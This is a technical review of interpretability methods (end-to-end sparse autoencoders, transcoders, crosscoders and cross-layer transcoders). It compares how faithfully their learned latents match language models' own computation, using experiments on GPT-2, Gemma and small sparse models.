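Let y be the original predictions and ŷ the predictions with the SAE in place, and let S be the sum of the latent values. Braun and colleagues compared three losses:

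- Local: ‖x − x̂‖² + φS
- Output only: KL(ŷ, y) + φS
- Output and later layers: KL(ŷ, y) + φS + (β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, l is the SAE's layer, and L is the number of layers. The last term sums the squared differences between the new and original activations at each later layer k, and β sets its weight.

The SAEs had 46,080 latents and were trained on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from 0, using about 410 million tokens. The table compares SAEs that raised GPT-2's next-word loss by similar amounts from its normal value of 3.139 on the test text. "Latents in use" counts those that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

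| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in next-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Output only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Output and later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
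| 10 | Output only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Output and later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The local SAEs needed at least about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAEs for similar performance. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the local SAEs more data or a larger dictionary barely helped.

The comparison favours end-to-end SAEs because they were trained on nearly the same quantity that it measures. Braun and colleagues expected this objection and argue that a better explanation of a network accounts for more of its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. Their argument justifies the training method, but once the SAEs are optimised for a low loss, achieving one is no longer independent evidence that the latents are the right ones.

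Better evidence comes from the direction in which layer 10's activations vary most. Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component in this direction with the component from another input, at every position except the first. This changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 principal directions. The local SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. It also had 593 latents in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, compared with 2 for the SAE trained on output and later layers. Here, in a real network, an SAE used hundreds of latents on variation that has little effect on the network's predictions.

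The gain in efficiency did not make the latents harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues scored language-model explanations of about 200 latents from each SAE. At similar L0, latents from SAEs trained on output and later layers scored about the same as those from local SAEs. At similar next-word loss, the latents from SAEs trained on output and later layers scored higher by 0.08 in layer 2 and 0.10 in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10. The local SAE at layer 6 also split the word "by" into many narrow latents, for phrases such as "led by" and "posted by", while the SAE trained on output and later layers had broader ones.

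### The right output by another route

A dictionary can match the network's output without the network reaching that output in its usual way. In the x² example, a latent along the first neuron could replace the activations for both 2 and −2 with (4,0,0,0). The next layer would still receive 4, although no input ever produces that activation. Many other directions would match the output equally well. The penalty on latent values would favour (1,2,1,2), because a latent of length one in that direction needs the smallest value to produce a given output. Counting active latents would not favour any of these directions over the others.

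GPT-2 shows signs of the same freedom. Two output-only SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different latents, while pairs of local SAEs learned similar ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports the same pattern for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. In a small four-layer language model, the average cosine similarity between closest latents from two runs was 0.81 with local training and 0.44 with end-to-end training.

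The output-only SAEs also changed GPT-2's activations much more than the local SAEs did at every later layer. Some of this difference is in length. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so an SAE can return a much shorter activation without much effect on the output. At layer 10, the output-only SAE's rebuilt activations averaged 15% of the original length, compared with 91% for the local SAE. Correcting for length reduced the differences a lot, but the output-only SAE still matched the later activations less well.

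The third loss discourages such detours by penalising any change in the later activations. With this loss, errors in the later layers were almost as low as with the local SAE, and separate runs again learned similar latents, while L0 stayed close to its value with the output-only loss.

However, similar activations don't prove that the computation is the same. In the x² example, all the tied directions send the same number to the next layer, so the third loss can't distinguish them either. This loss can also bring back the original problem. The residual stream carries information forward whether or not any layer reads it, so the loss partly rewards preserving variation that nothing uses. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may encourage less important features. They also tuned its weight, β, to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10.

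Bushnaq and colleagues found stronger evidence of detours when they replaced all four of their model's feedforward blocks with transcoders trained on output divergence. In the first arrangement, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in the second, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Faithful copies of the blocks should do about equally well in both. The transcoders trained in the first arrangement raised the next-word loss by as little as 0.18 in that arrangement, but by 2.9 to 3.5 in the second. Those trained in the second did badly in the first because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying the blocks. The training loss had no later-layer term, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the output-only loss than against the third loss.

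End-to-end latents don't seem to have unusually strong effects on the output either. Lee and Heimersheim took the layer 6 SAEs from Braun and colleagues and moved activations along the directions of latents that weren't active in the text. At similar L0, the output-only directions changed GPT-2's predictions least. For small movements, local directions had more effect than those from the third loss, but the gap narrowed for larger movements. This is limited evidence against end-to-end training, since a latent may matter only on inputs where it is normally active.

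### A short adjustment at the end

Most later work applies the idea more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and switched to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

He reset α for each batch so that the two terms counted equally. This removed 20% to 50% of the rise in next-word loss and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, though it did worse at k = 20, the sparsest setting.

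Other repairs gave similar gains, but combining them added little. Even a very restricted correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half the benefit. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple, easily fixed error. If so, much of the difference in next-word loss between local and end-to-end SAEs may have little to do with which latents they contain. Chen and colleagues make the same point by adjusting the language model around an unchanged SAE, which removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss, though the SAE then described a slightly different model.

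Full end-to-end SAEs also scored lower than the others on several tests of their latents, including one for absorption, despite similar next-word loss. Karvonen suggests they may have learned different features. These could be closer to the model's computation but harder to detect with current tests, though he has no direct evidence for that.

By late 2025, end-to-end training was an optional finishing step even in large projects. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models on reconstruction and fine-tuned only a few of them on output divergence. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an experiment in fine-tuning only the decoder, which can change the latents' directions but not when they fire. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses output divergence to evaluate a dictionary.

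Bushnaq and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original method, now decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. They still train on output divergence but make the test harder. Removing any combination of the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need should leave the output unchanged, even if a search picks the combination to change the output as much as possible. Their decomposition doesn't fully pass, since the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and about 25 after 160. They also suspect that a network could have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct one.

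### Which inputs and which divergence

Output fidelity depends on the test inputs. If researchers tested the x² network only on positive numbers, an SAE that ignored the two neurons for negative inputs would score perfectly, even though it would make the network output 0 for every negative input. Output fidelity can also understate the importance of rare features. A latent that prevents a loss increase of 1 on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.0001, while the increases in the table range from 0.015 to 0.145. The same latent could be important on a different collection of text.

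The direction of the KL divergence can also reverse a ranking, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are usually different. Let P be the original model's predictions and Q its predictions with a dictionary in place. Suppose P gives one token a probability of 10% and another 90%. Dictionary A lowers the first token's probability to 1%, and dictionary B raises it to 30%. KL(P‖Q) is 0.144 for A and 0.116 for B, so B is better by that measure. KL(Q‖P) is 0.071 for A and 0.154 for B, so A is better. KL(P‖Q) more heavily penalizes nearly ruling out a token that had some probability in the original model, while KL(Q‖P) more heavily penalizes promoting a token that was unlikely.

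## Transcoders tested against known neurons

A dictionary trained to preserve a network's final output can do so using different computations from the network's own. Transcoders have less freedom to do this because each one has to imitate a single step of the computation, usually a feedforward block. This block is the part of a transformer layer that contains the layer's neurons and processes each token separately. If a transcoder imitates the block well, its latents may match the units the block uses. Researchers can check this in a network whose units they know.

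### Predicting a block's output from its input

Let x be the vector that enters the block and y the vector that comes out. An SAE trained on the output and a transcoder have the same parts, and can have the same size and sparsity. Leaving out the offsets, their losses are:

- SAE: ‖y − D·TopK(Ey)‖²
- Transcoder: ‖y − D·TopK(Ex)‖²

The SAE and the transcoder both rebuild y as a weighted sum of a few columns of D, but the SAE computes the weights from y, while the transcoder computes them from x. Each transcoder latent therefore has an input direction (its row of E), which determines when it is active, and an output direction (its column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction. A neuron in the block has the same two parts, so researchers can compare latents with neurons directly.

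Access to a block's input can help a transcoder identify which neurons were active. Suppose the block has three neurons, which add multiples of u = (1,0), v = (0,1) and w = (1,1)/√2 to the output. One input activates the first neuron at 2 and the second at 1. Another activates the first at 1 and the third at √2. Both outputs are (2,1). The SAE receives only this output, so it has to give both cases the same code, which is wrong for at least one of them. A transcoder receives two different inputs and can give each its own code, but it doesn't have to, since either code produces the right output. However, each latent uses the same row of weights to score every input, and copying a neuron's own row is one way to get all of those scores right.

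An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, argues that a transcoder's mechanism can differ only to a limited extent from the network's, because the transcoder has to predict the true result after a single nonlinear step. The article compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably makes them the same algorithm. Dictionaries that span several layers are less constrained, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

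Ordinary transcoders can also diverge from the known neurons. In a simple version of the article's example with absolute values and repeated data, a block turns (x₁, x₂) into (|x₁|, |x₂|) using four neurons: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Most inputs have one nonzero number, between −1 and 1, but the input (1,1) also occurs often, and the block uses two neurons for it. A TopK transcoder with k = 1 can copy the four neurons and add a fifth latent with the score √2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output direction (1,1)/√2. On (1,1), the fifth latent has the highest score, 1.41, and produces the correct output alone. On all other inputs, its score is zero or negative. This transcoder is exact and sparser than the block, but its fifth latent matches no neuron in the block. Predicting the block's output from its input therefore doesn't remove the incentive to merge features.

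### Early comparisons with SAEs

Two earlier papers had proposed transcoders without exploring them in detail. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed them into a method for tracing computations through feedforward blocks in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The direct effect of a latent in one block on a latent in a later block, at the same token, equals the first latent's value times the dot product of its output direction and the second latent's input direction. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection between the two latents. With SAEs, the connection between latents runs through many neurons and changes from one input to the next.

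In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a GPT-2 latent responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its connections back to latents for an opening bracket, surnames, years and semicolons, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activate it confirmed the guess.

They also judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable, without knowing which method each latent came from. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved next-word loss at least as well as SAEs with the same L0. However, they had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs.

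Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a clearer difference in interpretability but a mixed result for fidelity. On Pythia 160M with k = 32, one of their explanation scores was 75% for SAE latents and 85% for transcoder latents. The model's next-word loss rose by 1.10% with the SAE inserted and by 1.23% with the transcoder inserted. At k = 64, the gap was wider, with increases of 0.79% and 1.46%. The SAE's smaller increase is understandable, since it receives the vector it has to rebuild and the transcoder doesn't.

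A skip transcoder reversed the result. It adds a linear map from the block's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for what the map misses. Loss rose by only 0.73% at k = 32 and 0.59% at k = 64, and interpretability did not decline. But the map is dense, so part of the computation no longer passes through the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues also found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

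Transcoders' fidelity advantage is also small outside language. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical designs on an image generator, and the transcoders matched or slightly beat the SAEs. None of these comparisons shows whether the latents are the block's own units, because nobody knows what those units are in an ordinary network.

### A language model with known units

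In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feedforward block has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule leaves only eight of them active on each token. The block's output is therefore a weighted sum of eight known vectors, the form that SAEs and transcoders assume.

To check that the neurons also matter individually, Korznikov and colleagues searched on 16 prompts for small sets of neurons that could produce the model's prediction with all others switched off. For 15 of the prompts, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. Eleven were enough to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model can sometimes make the same prediction without these neurons. Three neurons were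 enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the word kept 90% of its probability when those three were switched off.

They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's block, giving both the correct dictionary size and the correct k. For each neuron's output vector, they found the latent with the closest direction and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

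The ranking didn't depend on using the correct k. At k = 4, half the true value, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. At k = 16, twice the true value, they were 0.720 and 0.469. Two other sparsity rules gave the same ranking. Both methods did slightly better at k = 16 than at the true k and clearly worse at k = 4, which fits the earlier evidence that too few active latents do more harm than too many.

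An average of 0.709 is only a rough match, and the transcoder's input directions matched the neurons' less well, at 0.564. One latent can also be the closest match for several neurons, so the measure doesn't show that each neuron has its own latent.

The SAE's low score is surprising because its sparsity assumption holds exactly here. The 8,192 true vectors, with eight active at a time, would reconstruct every output perfectly, and the SAE's dictionary was large enough to include them all. Korznikov and colleagues think SAEs can reach a low reconstruction error with directions that fit the geometry of the outputs but are unrelated to how the block produces them.

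The gap could also come from the SAE's encoder. Even with the true dictionary, the SAE needs a linear map that picks out the right eight neurons from y alone, and such a map may not exist for 8,192 overlapping vectors in 256 dimensions. The transcoder needs a map that picks them out from x, which exists because the block uses it. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the transcoder also did better when its k or its sparsity rule differed from the block's. But in those runs its encoder still took the same input vector as the neurons and processed it in much the same way. Classical sparse coding, which solves for each input's code separately, would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE's encoder.

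### Can a sparse network stand in for an ordinary one?

The model learned its neurons from real text, which makes it a better test than synthetic data with directions chosen by the researcher. But it is very small, and its blocks are unusually easy for a transcoder to copy because they have essentially the same structure as a TopK transcoder. In an ordinary block, many more neurons are active at once, and one neuron may represent several features.

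Korznikov and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which it did with an error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron's activity went mostly to about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for the words "again" and "in", and for expressions of time. This resembles the mixed neurons of real language models, which supports the idea that ordinary blocks are compressed versions of wider, sparser ones. But the compression was part of the experiment's design, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same thing.

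A closer test would train a transcoder on the ordinary block and check whether it recovers the 8,192 original neurons. Korznikov and colleagues don't report one. Until someone runs one, the SAE's failure seems more likely to carry over to ordinary networks than the transcoder's partial success. The SAE failed even though its assumption held and it was given the right settings, and it will have neither advantage in an ordinary network. The transcoder partly succeeded with the same advantages and a target of almost exactly its own form.

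Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that the number of active neurons in a feedforward block can be cut from 64 to 8 without losing accuracy if the block is made about 2.3 times as wide. If that holds at larger scales, developers could train sparse networks that need no separate dictionary for their feedforward blocks.

### Neurons as a rival dictionary

Most researchers set aside the neurons of ordinary networks as too polysemantic to be useful units. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) showed that raw neurons can sometimes give circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from learned latents. Neurons are also attractive as a dictionary because the network fixes their number and directions, so they don't depend on a seed or a dictionary size.

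Two adjustments make them comparable with latents. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input, an "up" reading a and a "gate" reading b, after passing b through a smooth version of ReLU. When b is large and positive, the neuron's value is close to

ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]

A large positive value therefore means a + b is large, and a large negative value means a − b is large. The sum and difference correspond to two nearly perpendicular input directions, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They then keep only the k strongest neurons on each token.

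Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these units with the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many latents were near-copies of single neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but fire far more often than other latents. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of one dictionary and 64% of its activity at the 0.6 threshold. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 83%. At the stricter threshold, their share of activity, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, is lower. It ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders, with a median of 51%. Neuron features therefore typically account for about half of late-layer activity, but the share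 depends on the threshold, the layer and the transcoder. They are usually less common in early layers.

These results support the idea that imitating a block makes latents more like its neurons, but a further experiment shows that a low imitation error is weak evidence that the units are the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new block to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. It had the same design and number of neurons, so a perfect copy was possible. The new block left just 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained, but only 73% of the original neurons had a match in it. With an eighth as many neurons, it still explained 85% of the variance while matching only 0.9% of the originals.

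### Recurrence and local behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent with a cosine above 0.7 in both directions. With about 32,000 latents and a TopK rule, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With about a million latents, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary 32 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents.

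However, the result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU instead of TopK, a pair of dictionaries with 262,000 latents shared 67,000. Only 13,000 latents were neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the shared latents matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain these. Unless the training method produced them, they contradict the paper's summary that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the block.

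Starting weights explain some of the instability. In TopK transcoders, the input directions of latents that weren't neuron features often stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine of 0.48, while those of neuron features moved well away. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the input directions at neuron directions instead, the share of latents whose input direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore approximate a block equally well while differing greatly in how closely they follow its neurons, and the choice of starting weights affects which one training produces.

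Another test compares how the block and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian is the table of these responses. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. Two functions can have similar outputs but different Jacobians. For example, the four-neuron approximation of x² from the previous section stays close to the true curve, but just above x = 0 its slope is 1, while the curve's is almost 0.

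For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active latent, so researchers can separate the contributions of different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the block's, treating each as one long vector. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other latents together scored about 0.05. Across the late layers, an equal number of the block's strongest neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder.

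This is the best evidence that many of the other latents help predict the block's output without reproducing how the block computes it. The test covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski ran it only on JumpReLU transcoders.

The results are less clear when latents are switched off. An earlier study traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one block. Removing them lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the output, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron lowered it to 75%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further when they were removed along with the 63, which suggests that they contribute to addition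 when the closer matches are missing.

### Different measures, different winners

Transcoders still have clear advantages over neurons. They reconstruct the block's output much more accurately, and they have latents for specific word pairs that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they chose the unit that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. In Gemma 3 4B, 76% of the pairs passed this test with transcoder latents and none did with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate for latents was 22% with one training method and 3% with another, so this advantage also depends on how the transcoder is trained.

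Finding a word pair doesn't show that the network uses it as a unit. Shi and colleagues point out that people can describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the word pairs are the model's own features, but they describe one case where combining neurons seems justified. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to other things too. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for "red".

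Output divergence can favour either transcoders or neurons. To measure it, researchers replace each feedforward block with a more interpretable component, creating what *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model, and compare this model's predictions with the original's. Keeping only the strongest neurons gives much higher divergence than using a transcoder. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the divergence fell below the transcoders'.

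They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on output divergence and the transcoders got no matching correction. Karvonen found that brief training of this kind also removes much of the loss that SAEs cause. A fair test would apply the same correction to both the neurons and the transcoders.

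The table lists the measures on which Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two.

| Measure | Better result |
|---|---|
| Error in the block's output | Transcoders |
| Output divergence, neurons uncorrected | Transcoders |
| Output divergence, neurons corrected | Neurons |
| Match to the block's Jacobian, late layers | Neurons, or about equal |
| Detecting word pairs | Transcoders |
| 113 other classification tasks, one unit each | Neurons |

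All but the last two rows are reasonable readings of "match the network's computation", but they give different results because they weight errors differently. Error in the block's output counts every part of the output equally, including parts that later layers don't use. Output divergence counts only errors that affect the prediction, and allows a correction that belongs to neither dictionary. The Jacobian measures the effect of small changes to the input, which matters most to researchers who plan to edit the network. A researcher who replaces the block without changing its inputs has more reason to rely on output divergence, and could reasonably choose the other dictionary.

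## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers or two models

Tests on a single block have given conflicting results about whether transcoders or neurons match it better, and they don't cover the rest of the network. A crosscoder covers more by representing the activations of several layers, or of two models, with one shared code.

### One code, several decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute the code from all the layers together and rebuild each layer with its own decoder:

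z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + mₗ

The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖

Here dᵢₗ is the direction that latent i adds at layer l. If its length is zero, the latent contributes nothing to that layer.

A feature that appears in one layer of the residual stream is often still present several layers later. Lindsey and colleagues give an example with five layers. Two features are present throughout, and the network combines them into a third, present in the last three layers. Training a separate SAE on each layer would require 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents, but an ideal crosscoder would need only three. The other ten SAE latents are duplicates, and their number depends on how many layers the researcher trained SAEs on. Counting each feature once removes this dependence and gives a shorter description of the same network.

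A second layer can also settle questions that one layer leaves open. In the first section's example, two networks had the same activations, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), but the next layer used only the first coordinate in one and computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) in the other. Suppose that (0,0) occurs too. A crosscoder on both layers can rebuild the first network exactly with latents for u and v. Those two latents can't rebuild the second network, because its neuron fires only when u and v occur together, and no weighted sum of the latents gives that pattern. The crosscoder therefore needs another latent that fires only for (1,1). In the first network, it still needs the latent for v, even though the next layer doesn't use v.

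On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, although it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. Many latents contributed to most layers, and their directions often drifted from one layer to the next. An earlier method identified a feature across layers by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the inputs on which it fires, so the number of features depends partly on the definition used.

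A latent that writes to many layers may not represent a feature found in all of them. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that only one or two layers effectively determine when a typical crosscoder latent fires, even though its decoder lengths are spread evenly across layers.

The penalty is also no lower when one latent represents a feature across layers than when each layer has its own latent. A latent with value 1 and a direction of length one in each of five layers adds 5λ to the loss. Five latents with the same value and direction length, each writing to one layer, together add the same amount. The main incentive to share a latent is that it leaves more of the dictionary free for other features.

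### A base model and its chat version

Researchers also train crosscoders on two models instead of two layers. They do this to find out what changes when a developer trains a base model, which only continues text, to hold conversations. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, most of which were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) also found that model-specific latents tend to fire more often and be more polysemantic than shared ones.

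Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents aren't specific to one model at all. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using the standard measure of relative length:

½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent counts as chat-only if this is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

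The original penalty can push a latent into the chat-only group in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and c in the base model, and that one latent fires whenever it occurs. If the latent adds s to the base activation, it contributes (c − s)² + λs to the base model's part of the loss. This is lowest at s = c − λ/2, or at s = 0 if c is no more than λ/2. With λ = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the length of the base direction shrinks to 0 and that of the chat direction to 0.6. The relative length is then 1 instead of 0.8, so the latent looks chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

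The second way, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one latent shared by both models as for a separate latent in each. The crosscoder may therefore represent a shared concept with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect real differences in when the two models use a concept.

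Latent Scaling multiplies a latent's values by its chat direction and finds the scaling factor that best fits the result to the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's base reconstruction and to its error shows why a latent wrongly appeared chat-specific. If the concept shows up in the error, the cause is shrinkage, and if it shows up in the reconstruction, other latents have already captured it. The test checks only the chat direction, so it could miss a concept that the base model represents in a different direction.

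Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which weights each latent's value by the summed lengths of its directions, then keeps the n × k largest results across a batch of n inputs. This rule doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push useful directions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take up two of the n × k places when a shared latent would need only one. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

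| | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 (false) | 2,132 | 1 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |

Changing the sparsity rule cut the number of chat-only latents by a factor of about 24 for the same pair of models. BatchTopK nevertheless found more latents that were largely specific to the chat model (last row), though most of them fell below the 0.9 cutoff.

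To test what the latents do, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. For both crosscoders, adding all the latents removed 78% of the divergence over the first nine tokens tested. They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative length from each crosscoder and split them into a top and bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half removed 50% of the divergence and the bottom half 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Both crosscoders captured the change in behaviour about equally well, but relative length was a good guide to which latents were responsible for it only with BatchTopK.

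BatchTopK is also biased, in its case towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2. When they removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the number of genuine ones did not increase.

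The bias or the 0.9 cutoff may explain why the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to a model with extra medical training. The crosscoder trained with the original penalty found 246, of which 235 were false. But 158 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.6, so the zero count doesn't mean the training changed nothing.

### The step that disappears

A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the input of one feedforward block and helps predict the output of that block and every later one, with a separate decoder for each. If several layers build up the same feature, one latent can represent all their contributions, which makes the traced circuits much smaller. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal account probably differs from the network's actual mechanism.

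In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-block network that they built by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first block has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

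If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b are the same, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second block computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both blocks perfectly without using any latents in the second. Eight latents in the first block worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer directly into the second block's output. The other four detected pairs of equal inputs.

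If you erase e, f, g and h before the second block reads them, the network always outputs 0. The transcoder's circuit wrongly predicts that erasing them makes no difference, because in that circuit the answer comes straight from the first block's latents. Transcoders trained separately on each block did recover the second step.

The shortcut gets a lower loss because extra decoders add little penalty. Under TopK, which only counts active latents, they add none. Other cross-layer transcoders usually join all of a latent's decoders into one long vector and penalise its length. When the expression is true, the first block's output has length √2 and the second's has length 1. Ignoring the rescaling of outputs before training, one latent that writes both has a penalty of √3, about 1.73. Two latents that each write one have a total penalty of √2 + 1, about 2.41.

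In the forum discussion, a reader objected that a single block could compute the whole expression, so a one-step account might not matter. Lange and colleagues replied that the transcoder is meant to show how this network solved the task, which it does in two steps. They accept that a lookup table is easy to learn with only 16 possible inputs and may not be feasible in a language model.

Their evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers.

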